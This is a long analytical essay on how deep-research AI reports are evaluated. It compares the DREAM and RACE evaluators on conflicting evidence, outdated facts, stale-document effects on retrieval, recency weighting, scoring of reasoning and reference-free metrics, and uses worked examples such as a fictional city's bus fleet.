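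The checker in *DeepResearchEval* labels some conflicts between a report and the evidence "unknown". In one case, a report said a European coaching certificate took two years, while a sports magazine said three. Sources were also vague about the age of the players involved. A reader can't tell from the label whether the checker found conflicting evidence or found nothing.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes several reasons search results can conflict, including differences of opinion, outdated information and misinformation. A checker should prefer the newer source if a fact has changed and the more reliable source if one of them is wrong. If experts disagree, it should not take a side, and it should lower the score of a report that does.

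One remedy is a separate verdict for disputed claims. The fact-checker in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) can answer "conflicting", and must then cite both sides. Its instructions also say that the judge must not let repeated or copied passages outweigh the others. That rule would help with Norvale's buses, because ten news sites may have copied the magazine's figure, while the correct one appears only on the agency's site.

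*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) finds that judge models choose verdicts that take no side less often than they should, even when their instructions allow such verdicts. Anyone who added one to DREAM's four labels would therefore also have to test whether the judge applied it to disputed claims.

A model may also give more weight to a passage because of where it appears in the search results. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, study this position bias in models that check claims against retrieved evidence. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tries to reduce it by asking the judge the same question five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a vote.

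Shuffling can't add a page that the search never returned. If the agency's fleet list is too far down the results for the checker to open it, all five votes will be based on copies of the magazine's number. Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge retrieval bias as a limitation of DREAM. Neutral queries reduce the risk that a search will just confirm the claim, but they don't change which websites the search engine ranks highly.

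Using more than one search source can at least reveal the problem. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) compares evidence from Google, Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical research. Models were most confident in their verdicts when all three sources agreed and least confident when none did. Publishing the level of agreement beside each verdict would show readers which verdicts are less reliable. But this works only if the sources are independent, and a Wikipedia article about Norvale could have taken its number from the same magazine.

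## Measuring whether a report is up to date

An outdated claim is awkward for a fact-checker because reliable sources once supported it, as the Norvale bus agency's old fleet list supports the number 120. Presenting an old fact as current is one of three errors that a report can make about time:

- It can leave out a recent development, for instance by recommending the conversion of the northern depot without mentioning that the city sold the site last month.
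- It can present an old fact as current, such as the 120 buses.
- It can attach a true fact to the wrong date, for instance by saying that Norvale already had 210 electric buses in January 2025.

An evaluator has to know about a recent development to notice that a report omits it. It has to compare the report with a newer source to catch an outdated fact, and find out when a fact became true to catch a wrong date.

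For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a BBC-led study in which chatbots struggled to keep up with the new pope and the latest European leaders.

In one task from *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, an agent had to list the main funds that a manager ran as of 24 December 2025, counting only appointments that were public by then. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found an appointment that took effect on 23 December but became public on 25 December. It had both dates but checked only the effective date, so it wrongly included the fund.

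Huang and colleagues list two related errors in research reports: comparing data from incompatible periods and projecting a recent trend into the future without evidence. A report would make the first error if it compared Norvale's fleet in 2026 with a neighbouring city's in 2023.

A report can include old facts. *Mind2Report* (2026) describes an agent that writes commercial reports. The agent can use somewhat dated material if it is useful background and its date is clear, but not if it describes current conditions wrongly. Under this rule, the agent could write "Norvale had 120 electric buses in January 2025" but not "Norvale runs 120 electric buses".

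### How DREAM turns current facts into questions

DREAM measures currency with the fact checklist that its agent writes after researching the query. Ben Avraham and colleagues call the metric Key-Information Coverage. A report's score is the share of the checklist's yes-or-no questions that the judge model answers with yes:

KIC = (1/K) Σ_k v_k

where K is the number of questions and v_k is 1 if the answer to question k is yes and 0 if it is no. A report that contains 12 of 15 facts scores 0.80, or 80 on the published scale.

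One of the test queries asks for an update on TikTok's legal status in the United States, and in particular on how close the deadline is for ByteDance to sell its American operations. RACE's judge produced 11 criteria for comprehensiveness and insight. DREAM's agent, searching in December 2025, produced 14 questions. Some of them cover the same ground:

| Subject | RACE's criterion | DREAM's question |
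|---|---|---|
| The law | Does the report identify the law behind the possible ban and explain it? | Does it name the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act? |
| The deadline | Does it give the exact initial deadline and explain possible extensions? | Does it say that the current deadline is January 23, 2026? |
| The sale | Does it analyse the practical barriers to a sale? | Does it mention the joint-venture deal that ByteDance signed in mid-December 2025? |

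A report based on information from January 1, 2025, could fully meet RACE's criterion by giving the original deadline of January 19, 2025, and explaining how the president could extend it. But it would fail DREAM's question, because President Trump had extended the deadline several times by December 2025.

Five of DREAM's 14 questions ask about facts that were public before 2025: the name of the law, the consequences of missing the deadline, the support from both parties in Congress, the security concerns and TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. A report that was a year out of date could still score about 36 (5/14), and more if the judge was lenient.

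### Reports from 2024 and 2025, scored in December 2025

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the metric on 20 fast-changing topics. For each topic, the Smolagents agent wrote three reports. One used current information, and the other two simulated an agent whose knowledge ended on January 1, 2025 or January 1, 2024. To do this, the researchers added a time limit to the agent's instructions and removed newer pages from its search results. They then scored all the reports with DREAM's checklist and with two parts of RACE:

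| Average score | Current | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, Key-Information Coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| RACE, comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE, insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

DREAM's average fell by more than 34 points for reports that were a year behind, while RACE's score for comprehensiveness did not fall at all. The individual topics varied more than the averages suggest. In this table, each cell gives the scores of the current, January 2025 and January 2024 reports, in that order:

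| Topic | DREAM | RACE, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The current pope and his policies | 64.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 48.29, 53.80, 55.75 |
| Latest Best Picture winner | 84.87, 6.13, 6.13 | 51.44, 48.22, 51.18 |
| TikTok deadline | 95.83, 50.00, 16.58 | 48.61, 51.67, 43.71 |
| Choice of Disney's next chief executive | 100.00, 88.35, 64.53 | 48.32, 53.94, 48.89 |
| Best methods for predicting protein structure | 65.75, 71.88, 18.88 | 48.82, 49.73, 45.86 |
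| Supply of GLP-1 drugs | 73.70, 82.78, 56.13 | 51.09, 47.05, 42.01 |
| US Strategic Bitcoin Reserve | 81.33, 33.00, 11.44 | 48.34, 79.21, 82.53 |
| Civil war in Sudan | 81.67, 52.00, 0.00 | 48.32, 48.72, 0.00 |

The papacy is the clearest case. Pope Francis died in April 2025, so an agent with older information would have written about the wrong pope. DREAM gave both older reports 0, but RACE scored them higher than the current one. If a judge only checks whether a report covers the pope's background and policies, a report on Francis can score as well as one on Leo XIV.

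DREAM's score rose for the January 2025 reports on protein structures and on GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. One likely reason is that the agent wrote each report in a separate run. Pykälä and Kaski's ten reports on one prompt had few names in common, so an older report could easily mention more of the facts on a list by chance. With only one report per topic and date, the experiment can't separate this variation from the effect of the date. The averages over 20 topics are more trustworthy than any one row.

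Two of RACE's results look like faults. The January 2024 report on Sudan got 0 from both methods, although the war had begun in April 2023 and there was plenty to write about. The agent probably failed to produce a usable report.

The Bitcoin scores are even stranger. Under RACE's formula, a report can score 79.21 only if the reference report got about 2.6 out of 10 or less. If all three reports were compared with the same reference, the judge must have given the current report an even lower mark than the reference, yet DREAM gave that report 81.33.

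Without Sudan and Bitcoin, RACE's average comprehensiveness scores are 50.20 for current reports, 48.49 for reports a year behind and 45.20 for reports two years behind. DREAM's are 79.11, 45.05 and 24.18. RACE therefore responds to old information, but weakly, and its compressed scale makes the effect look smaller than it is. When its scores are converted back into marks relative to the reference, reports a year behind lose roughly 7% and reports two years behind lose roughly 18%. DREAM's scores fall by 43% and 69%.

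### Missing news, old statements and expired questions

Much of the fall in DREAM's score follows from the experiment's design. The agent that wrote the checklists could read pages from 2025, but the date filter blocked those pages for the agent that wrote the older reports. A report that stops in January 2024 can't mention a deal from December 2025. Still, the experiment confirms that the checklists contain recent facts and that the judge detects when a report omits them. RACE's criteria neither contain such facts nor detect their absence.

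Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to be agentic to judge whether a report is current. But DREAM differs from RACE in several ways besides its search tools. Its questions contain specific facts, need only a yes or no, and involve no reference report. To find out how much the search tools contributed, the researchers could have scored the same reports with a yes-or-no checklist that a model wrote without searching.

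People can also write current facts into a rubric. For *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 everyday and professional research tasks, experts wrote 4,014 criteria and looked up the facts in authoritative sources. About 40% of the criteria name a specific number, event or document, and the judge needs no web access. The experts' work took more than 4,500 hours, so an agent's main advantages are that it is cheaper and can repeat the work whenever the facts change.

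A more serious limitation is that Key-Information Coverage counts only the facts a report includes, with no penalty for false or outdated statements. If the Norvale report gives 210 buses in the summary and 120 in a table, the answer to "Does the report state that Norvale runs 210 electric buses?" is still yes. A strict judge might withhold the point, but the metric doesn't require it.

The older reports lacked recent facts, and many must also have presented old facts as current, so their low scores don't show which problem the metric detected. A better test would add one outdated sentence to a current report and change nothing else. Judging by the formula, the score would usually stay the same. DREAM's separate check of factual correctness might catch the sentence if it were among the 30 claims DREAM selects, but the researchers did not run that check on these reports.

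Wrong dates are also likely to go unnoticed unless a question includes the date. A report could say that Norvale has had 210 electric buses since January 2025 and get the point for the number even if the date was wrong.

An up-to-date report can also get a low score. The current report on military tensions between the United States and Venezuela scored 46.88, and the current report on the papacy scored slightly less than the January 2024 report on Disney. Some reports contain different facts from those chosen by the agent that wrote the checklist, and longer reports have more room for both sets. Evaluators could label each question with the date its answer became true and publish a separate score for questions with recent answers. For TikTok, that score would cover nine questions.

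The published scores also don't quite match the published list of 14 questions. A report graded on that list could score 92.86 or 100 but not 95.83, so the researchers probably averaged over several lists or several runs.

The questions themselves go out of date, some very quickly. One of the TikTok questions is whether the report gives about 31 days as the time left until the deadline. That figure was correct in late December 2025 but no longer correct a week later. The joint-venture deal was due to close on January 22, 2026, and a report that correctly describes the situation after the closing should not give January 23 as the current deadline.

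*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable portion of the answer keys in older tests of factual knowledge had become outdated. These keys marked correct answers as wrong, and they tended to penalize newer models more because those models' answers were more up to date. A DREAM checklist could start marking correct answers as wrong in the same way within weeks.

DREAM can create a new list for each date, which is an advantage over a rubric that takes thousands of hours to write. However, a score of 80 in December and 70 in June would then come from different questions, and the questions alone might explain the difference. To compare agents fairly, an evaluator would have to run them all on the same day and score them with the same list.

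### Outdated evidence can overturn a correct answer

The agent that writes the checklist also has to avoid outdated pages, but search tools that rank pages by similarity of meaning give it little help. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured how similar such a tool scored pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted an original statement had an average similarity to it of 0.81, and statements that repeated it averaged 0.80. "Norvale runs 120 electric buses" and "Norvale runs 210 electric buses" differ by one number, so a search is likely to return both.

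In Yadav's tests on software facts that had changed, a small model answering from such search results gave the old value 15 to 40% of the time. Yadav develops a commercial memory system meant to solve this problem, and the tests used simple statements built from templates, so the percentages may not carry over to research reports.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied what happens when a model that would otherwise answer correctly reads an old document. They collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose correct answers had changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

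The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept the ones that the model got right. They then added a single outdated document, a short statement of the old recommendation with its year, and measured

P = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document

On medical questions, the document led Llama-3.1-8B to abandon 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B to abandon 37%, even though the prompt did not tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. After reading one outdated document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, but only 16 of 79 in the other three fields.

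An evaluator is in a similar position to the models that received the instruction, because it has to base its verdict on the evidence it retrieves. If DREAM's fact-checker finds only the fleet list from January 2025, it may label the correct figure of 210 as contradicted, even if the judge model has learned about the new buses. The experiment shows that a judge's own knowledge is a poor safeguard against an old page, although it is a harsher test than normal fact-checking, where a checker usually compares several pages.

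### Publication dates and end dates

The obvious remedy is to give the judge the dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 of the changes, for which official sources showed exactly when the old advice stopped applying. They gave a model the same old document in two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. The old answer was right when that date fell before the change and wrong when it fell after.

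They call the result the applicability gap:

G = R_valid − R_outdated

R_valid is how often the model gave the old answer while it was still right, and R_outdated is how often it gave the old answer after the change. The gap between the two is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for a model that ignores the date. Two other versions of the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

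| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The models hardly changed their answers when given only dates. When the end date was stated explicitly, the two large models almost always changed theirs, but the small ones often did not.

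The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. A document from 2023 and a question from 2026 don't imply that the advice has changed, since plenty of advice lasts longer than three years. The model could have information about the change only if it was in the training data. So the experiment shows more about what information models need than about how well they handle dates.

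An evaluator that searches therefore needs more than the current date and the publication dates of its sources. To reject the figure of 120 buses, the judge also needs evidence that the agency has bought more since January 2025. The evaluator should search for changes as well as the fact itself, and pass the result to the judge in plain words, such as "the agency replaced this list in June 2026".

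It can be hard to tell when a fact stopped being true. Ahmed and colleagues chose cases in which an official source gave the end date, but nobody announces when a count of buses goes out of date, and often the only sign is a newer count. The results also suggest that a small, cheap judge would be a poor choice for this step, even with good evidence.

A model that labels a source as outdated may still rely on it when it answers a question. When asked to label the medical documents, Llama-3.1-8B called all 87 outdated ones superseded, but it also called 39 of the 87 current ones superseded, so its labels were unreliable. When a different prompt gave it the same outdated advice and told it to follow the document, it gave the old answer to 32 of the 53 questions it could answer correctly without help.

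### Why the newest source is not always the best

An evaluator that always prefers the newest page may avoid outdated facts but miss relevant ones. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested this approach on 130 facts from software projects, each of which had changed once. Sorting the retrieved statements by date cut outdated answers from 36% to under 1%, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.8%, and the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions. The newest statements were often about something else, and they probably pushed the relevant ones out of the material the model received.

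Most systems mix relevance and date instead of sorting by date alone. Ahmed and colleagues used the score

s = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 · supersession

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the document says that it replaces earlier advice. Suppose a search on Norvale's fleet finds the agency's annual report for 2025, with a similarity of 0.9, and a 2026 article about bus fares, with a similarity of 0.5. If these are the oldest and newest pages and neither mentions a replacement, the annual report scores 0.45 and the article 0.75. The evaluator would read about fares.

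In the researchers' tests, this formula lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right. It made little difference when the dates were missing. When the dates were wrong, the system never ranked the current document first.

No single recency weight works on all data. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) reports a search over about 850,000 logged events. One setting found the newest event every time, while the setting that had worked on artificial data never did. The paper also notes that preferring recent pages has no effect if the first search missed the newest one. An evaluator should therefore search for recent pages from the start, not just reorder what it finds.

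Models also react to dates they should ignore. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages without changing the text. All seven models tested moved the passages with newer dates up the ranking. A website could similarly raise an old article's ranking by updating its date.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect from a page's collection date, the date on which someone saved it. The researchers gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia article, each with the date of its last edit, and asked about a day on which the newer version was right. They also gave each version a collection date, either the day in the question or the day after. This date doesn't show which version is more current, but accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points in five open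 models when the older version's collection date matched the day in the question. Telling the models to ignore the collection dates did not solve the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues' models hardly reacted to dates, whereas Oh and colleagues' models, which had two versions to choose from, often chose the one whose date looked like the date in the question. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the open models did not reliably interpret the dates in either experiment.

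Stronger models did much better when given both versions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. But GPT-5.5 did badly on Ahmed and colleagues' medical questions, where it was given only the outdated document. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the main risk for the best judges is that their search doesn't find the newer page.

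Sometimes the newest information is wrong for the question. Wang and colleagues tested 12 agents on *LifeSearch* and found that a common failure was using evidence from outside the requested period. If the official asks how large Norvale's fleet was at the end of 2025, a count from December 2026 doesn't answer the question, but a checklist based on the latest number would mark it correct.

The newest page can also contain an outdated fact. Yadav repeated the test on software facts after adding each old statement again at the end, as if someone had just reopened an old file. Sorting by date now gave 6.9% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for ordinary retrieval. A small model produced the answers, and Yadav chose facts with one clear change, but the problem doesn't depend on the model. Suppose an evaluator finds pages that give Norvale 120 buses, then 210, then 120 again. The city may have sold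 90 buses, or a journalist may have copied the old number. The values and dates are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out whether the last page reports a change or only repeats an earlier page.

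## Testing the reasoning in a report

A report can get every fact and date right and still argue badly. Suppose the Norvale report says that the city has added 90 electric buses since January 2025, that passenger numbers rose by 8% over the same period, and that more electric buses will therefore bring in more passengers. The first two claims are true, but the city also cut fares that year, and the report gives no reason to think that the electric buses attracted the extra passengers. A fact-checker that checks claims one at a time could approve the first two and find no evidence for or against the third.

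Other arguments fail in different ways, and some failures are easier to see from the text than others:

| Flaw | Example | What an evaluator needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported causal claim | Passenger numbers rose after the city bought electric buses, so the buses caused the rise | Careful reading to see the missing link; a search to find the fare cut |
| Circular argument | The northern depot must be suitable because the city plans to convert it, and the city should convert it because it is suitable | Careful reading |
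| False equivalence | Electric and diesel buses both break down, so they are equally reliable | The breakdown rates, which the report may not give |
| Selected evidence | Three studies found that electric buses cost less to run, so they are cheaper (five other studies found the opposite) | The studies that the report left out |

Agents also make such mistakes unprompted. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the logic of research reports, describes a market report on cell lysis devices, which break open cells in a laboratory. The report said that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand for the devices, but not which kind of laboratory work was growing or why that work needed more of them. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't check the reasoning. Another report, which advised someone on leaving a job for a funded PhD at Princeton, covered the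 financial risks and the career benefits but didn't explain how to weigh them against each other.

Selective use of evidence is harder to spot because every citation can be accurate. An agent can also end up with a one-sided sample by accident, since what it finds first affects what it searches for next and when it stops. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 200 questions from medical reviews. Each question had a fixed pool of studies, each scored from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Two models searched the pools with either the supporting or the opposing studies ranked first. The average score of the studies they read differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

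Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates the average for the whole pool from the studies an agent read, which reduced the difference to 0.15. The correction needs a defined pool and a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document. An outside evaluator of a commercial product has neither, so it can only search for the missing studies itself. It would often have reason to search, because the deep research systems that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions.

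### How DREAM scores an argument

DREAM's metric for arguments, Reasoning Quality, uses the reasoning probes. Each probe pairs a hard question about the research query with a plan for checking the report's argument against outside evidence.

An agent with search tools then carries out the plan. The score R starts at 10, and the agent deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores. The final score is

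RQ = R / 10

Ben Avraham and colleagues print two probes, and both mainly test facts and coverage. The first checks whether a blog post on training language models explains the mathematics of LoRA, a low-compute way to adapt a model by training two small matrices, and how to choose the matrices' size. Under the plan, the agent extracts the formulas from the post, reads the original LoRA paper, searches for practical guidelines and compares them. A post that left out LoRA would lose points even if its reasoning was flawless.

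The second probe checks whether a route around the world without planes makes geographical sense and whether transport exists between all the stops. The agent found that no passenger ferry crosses the Tasman Sea and that one border on the route had been closed since 1994. This is closer to a test of reasoning, because one missing link breaks the whole route, but the errors are factual, and DREAM's checks of facts and coverage might have caught some of them too.

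Across the three benchmarks, Smolagents' agent scored 69.16 for Reasoning Quality, LangChain's 57.28 and Tongyi's 45.48. Smolagents' reports were also by far the longest, which probably helps on probes that test whether a report covers something. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Tongyi's agent scored 40.56 on DeepResearch Bench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 56.20 with DeepSeek V3.2, but the three agents ranked in the same order with both.

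### A probe for a price cut

One query in DREAM's reasoning experiment is how a 10% price cut will affect next month's unit sales for a product line sold online. The probe, reports and numbers in the following example are invented.

A shop sells 1,000 lamps a month at €10 each. A report forecasts that cutting the price to €9 will raise sales to 1,250. As evidence, it correctly states that the shop cut the price by 10% last November and sold 25% more lamps than in October.

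The probe's question is "Does the report justify its forecast with evidence about the effect of the price cut itself?" The plan has four steps:

1. Extract the forecast, the evidence for it and any stated assumptions.
2. Look up how sales of similar products changed in the same period, and how strongly online demand usually responds to price.
3. Calculate the response that the report assumes and compare it with what the search found.
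4. Start with 10 points. Deduct 3 if the report treats a before-and-after change as the effect of the price, 2 if it assumes an unusually strong response without explaining why, and 2 if it ignores evidence against its forecast.

The usual measure of the response is the price elasticity of demand:

E = percentage change in units sold / percentage change in price

The report assumes an elasticity of 25 / (−10), or −2.5. The agent finds that lamp sales rose by about 15% last November even in shops that kept their prices the same, because people were buying presents. That leaves about 10 percentage points of the increase for the price cut, which gives an elasticity of about −1. Published estimates for similar products are between −0.8 and −1.8. The agent also finds a trade article about a rival shop whose 10% discount raised sales by only 9%.

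The report loses all 7 points and scores 0.3. A second report uses the same November figures but allows for the Christmas season. It forecasts sales of about 1,100, with a stated uncertainty, and keeps all 10 points. The shop's monthly revenue, now €10,000, would rise to €11,250 if the first report were right but fall to €9,900 if the second were.

A judge without search tools could have made the first deduction, because the report visibly treats a before-and-after change as the effect of the price. It might even have guessed that November is a busy month. It would have had more trouble with the other two deductions, which depend on what similar shops sold and what others have published.

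### Ten sound reports and ten flawed ones

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether evaluators notice bad arguments in good prose. They chose ten queries, six about what will happen, for instance to crop yields over 20 years of climate change, and four about which assumptions matter most for a forecast. For each query, the Smolagents agent wrote two equally fluent reports from the same source material, one with sound reasoning and one with deliberate flaws, such as the four in the table above.

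The researchers scored all 20 reports with Reasoning Quality and with RACE, and calculated how far the score fell from the sound report to the flawed one:

| | Median fall | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM, Reasoning Quality | 40.12% | 35.16% |
| RACE | 9.08% | 10.93% |

The paper's text gives the falls as about 40% and 9% and calls the second an average, but both figures are medians. DREAM's lead is somewhat smaller when the means are compared.

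RACE also gave some flawed reports a higher score than the sound report on the same query. The paper gives no count, only "frequently" in one place and "several" reports in another. The published chart's scale starts at −5%, so the reversals were probably small, and random variation between runs of the judge could explain some of them. Still, they are the best evidence against RACE in this experiment, because a useful judge should at least score the sound report above the flawed one.

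The gap between 40% and 9% is weaker evidence than it looks. Reasoning Quality covers only reasoning. The paper doesn't name a dimension for its RACE figures, so they are presumably overall scores, which also cover readability and whether the report followed instructions. The flaws were not supposed to affect either of those. RACE also scores each report by comparing it with a reference report, which compresses the scale.

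Suppose the sound report and the reference both get 8 out of 10 in every dimension. Because of the flaws in the other report, the judge cuts its mark for insight by 40%, to 4.8, and gives it 8 in the other dimensions. With the sample weights from RACE's instructions, where insight counts for 0.35, the flawed report's total is 6.88. Its final score is 6.88 / (6.88 + 8), or 46.2 on the published scale, only 7.5% below the sound report's 50. A judge that lowered marks for bad reasoning as much as DREAM did could therefore produce a smaller fall than the one RACE showed. Publishing the scores for insight alone, as the researchers did in their test of outdated reports, would have made the comparison fairer.

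The result also calls for caution because it comes from only ten pairs. If the score in one pair fell by 80% instead of 40%, the mean would move by four percentage points. The planted flaws, unsupported causal claims and cherry-picked evidence, also closely match the unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence that DREAM's metric penalises. A model told to argue badly may do so more blatantly than one that errs without being told to, such as the model that wrote the cell lysis report.

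The paper doesn't mention any check that the flawed reports contained the intended flaws or that the sound ones did not. Because the agent wrote two separate reports, they could differ in facts and coverage as well as logic. A probe like the one about LoRA would also detect those differences.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar but more tightly controlled test based on 300 reports. A model edited each report, sometimes adding one defect, such as a missing step in a causal argument, and sometimes changing only the presentation. Two trained people checked that each edit made the intended change and no others.

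Nobody yet knows the right answers to forecasting questions, so an evaluator can't look up the conclusion and has to examine the argument. That suits a test of reasoning, since a sound argument can lead to a forecast that turns out wrong. But the query about the price cut doesn't name a product or a shop. An evaluator has little specific to look up, so the experiment may not show how much search would help with a question about a real city's buses.

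### Better questions or better tools

As in the test of outdated reports, DREAM differs from RACE in more than its search tools. Its questions are directly about the argument, its scoring rules require the agent to deduct points for flaws, and the agent works in several steps. Ben Avraham and colleagues did not run the probes without search, so the larger fall may have come from the pointed questions rather than the tools.

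Zhao and colleagues' results support that explanation. Their judges had no search tools and compared pairs of reports in three ways: with no criteria, with general definitions of eight aspects of logic, and with questions written for the particular pair. Every judge in the comparison agreed with human experts least without criteria and most with the specific questions. The experts also agreed with one another more often with the specific questions (82% of comparisons) than without criteria (70%). *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, also briefly suggests in its findings that fine-grained judging could help.

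The *ReportLogic* test probably made the specific questions look better than they would in DREAM. The experts had used questions of this kind to choose the better reports, so judges with the same questions had an advantage. The model that wrote the questions had also read both reports, whereas DREAM's agent writes its probes without seeing any reports.

An evaluator with good questions can still miss gaps in an argument. The reasoning model o3 was relatively likely to overlook missing links, and the researchers suspect that it filled them in itself. Search could make this worse, because an evaluator that finds a study showing that electric buses attract passengers may overlook the lack of such evidence in the Norvale report.

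Tools also appear to matter. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges with and without the source material for the answers they were checking. On one set of answers, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the sources, compared with 0.336 for a mid-range judge that had them. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, adding the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points, while stating the requirements for the answer did most to reduce false alarms. The study tested errors in answers based on a known text, not flawed arguments, and the researchers supplied the source, so the judge didn't have to find it.

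The same approach would work for DREAM. One model would score the same pairs of reports under four conditions, with the same rules for deducting points:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction to look for flawed reasoning | A | B |
| DREAM's probes | C | D |

If flawed reports lost 10% in A, 35% in C and 40% in D, most of the gain would come from the questions. If they lost 15% in C and 40% in D, most of it would come from search. Conditions C and D should use identical probes. A further test could use probes that a model wrote from memory, to see whether search helps in writing them. Each report would need to be scored several times in each condition to show how much its scores vary by chance.

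Results should also be reported separately for each type of flaw. Search ought to help little with circular arguments, which are visible in the text, and most with cherry-picked evidence, where the evaluator has to find what the report left out. If search helped equally with both, the gain would more likely come from the evaluator taking more steps and reading the report more carefully than from what it found by searching.

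## Scoring without a reference report

DREAM scores a report's facts, coverage and arguments without comparing it with another report. Ben Avraham and colleagues consider this a strength, with some reason, since RACE still compares new reports with Google's from April 2025. But a reference report also gives everyone the same document to check a score against, and DREAM has no equivalent.

### What a reference report is good for

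Researchers first used references, usually written by people, to evaluate machine translations and summaries. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) give two reasons for doing without them: references are expensive and, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, hard to create. Both reasons apply to research reports.

Without a reference report, an evaluator can score a report on any question, including one first asked that morning. It also avoids marking new facts wrong because a reference is out of date, or taking points off a good report about battery prices because the reference was about the grid.

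A reference can also favour one competitor. *AgentDisCo* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform Rednote, and a benchmark of 100 questions on everyday matters such as travel and fashion. The benchmark uses RACE to score reports against references that AgentDisCo wrote. The judge therefore compares every rival's report, including its choice of topics and its style, with one written by the developers' own agent.

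Without a reference report, the evaluator's own mistakes are harder to find. If DREAM gives the Norvale report 60 for coverage, the report may be thin, or the checklist may cover the wrong things. A sceptic who doubts a RACE score can read the reference report and have another judge compare the same two texts. The sceptic can also read DREAM's checklist, but no independent document shows what should have been on it. Experts could write such a document for a sample of queries, but that would take the time DREAM is meant to save.

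### The hidden reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A translation model takes a source text x and looks for the output y that it rates most highly. A reference-free metric M also takes x and y and returns a number, so it can do the same job. Its favourite translation is

g(x) = argmax_y M(x, y)

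which means the y with the highest score. This is the best possible translation according to M, whether or not a person would agree. A metric with a human reference y* has the form M(x, y, y*), and a translation system can't search for the best score in this way because it doesn't have y*.

The researchers tried such searches on three metrics, two for translation and one for summaries. For German to English, they had one of the metrics, COMET-QE, choose among candidate translations. This raised the score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. But when metrics with human references scored the outputs from these searches, the results were often average or worse. Another metric, Prism-src, preferred a translation in which a man "has only one powerful cat" to the correct one, in which he has a hangover. (The German word *Kater* means both.)

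Deutsch and colleagues then took the output that each metric scored highest, treated it as if it were a human reference, and measured how similar other systems' outputs were to it. These similarity scores closely matched the metric's own scores, with average correlations of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88 for the three metrics, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Scoring without a reference was thus nearly the same as using the metric's top-scoring output as a hidden reference. An output better than that reference would lose points for being different from it.

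The metrics in these experiments were much simpler than today's judge models, and no people rated the outputs the searches found. An earlier study by Agrawal and others found no evidence that Prism-src's preference for similar outputs had distorted its rankings. COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings, was less likely to score machine translations above human ones. The risk raised in the objection therefore has to be measured for each metric.

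DREAM's fact checklist is a good example of a hidden reference. A report gets the top score if it contains every fact on the list. If the agent that writes the list includes the grid but omits driver training, a report gets credit only for covering the grid. A research agent that runs on a similar model and searches in a similar way is more likely to choose the same facts.

This could have affected DREAM's results. Its checklists come from an agent that works by writing code and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smolagents, the agent with the highest coverage, also works by writing code and runs on another Claude model, Opus 4.6. Smolagents may be the best of the three agents tested, but the experiment can't show how much of its score comes from its similarity to the agent that wrote the checklists.

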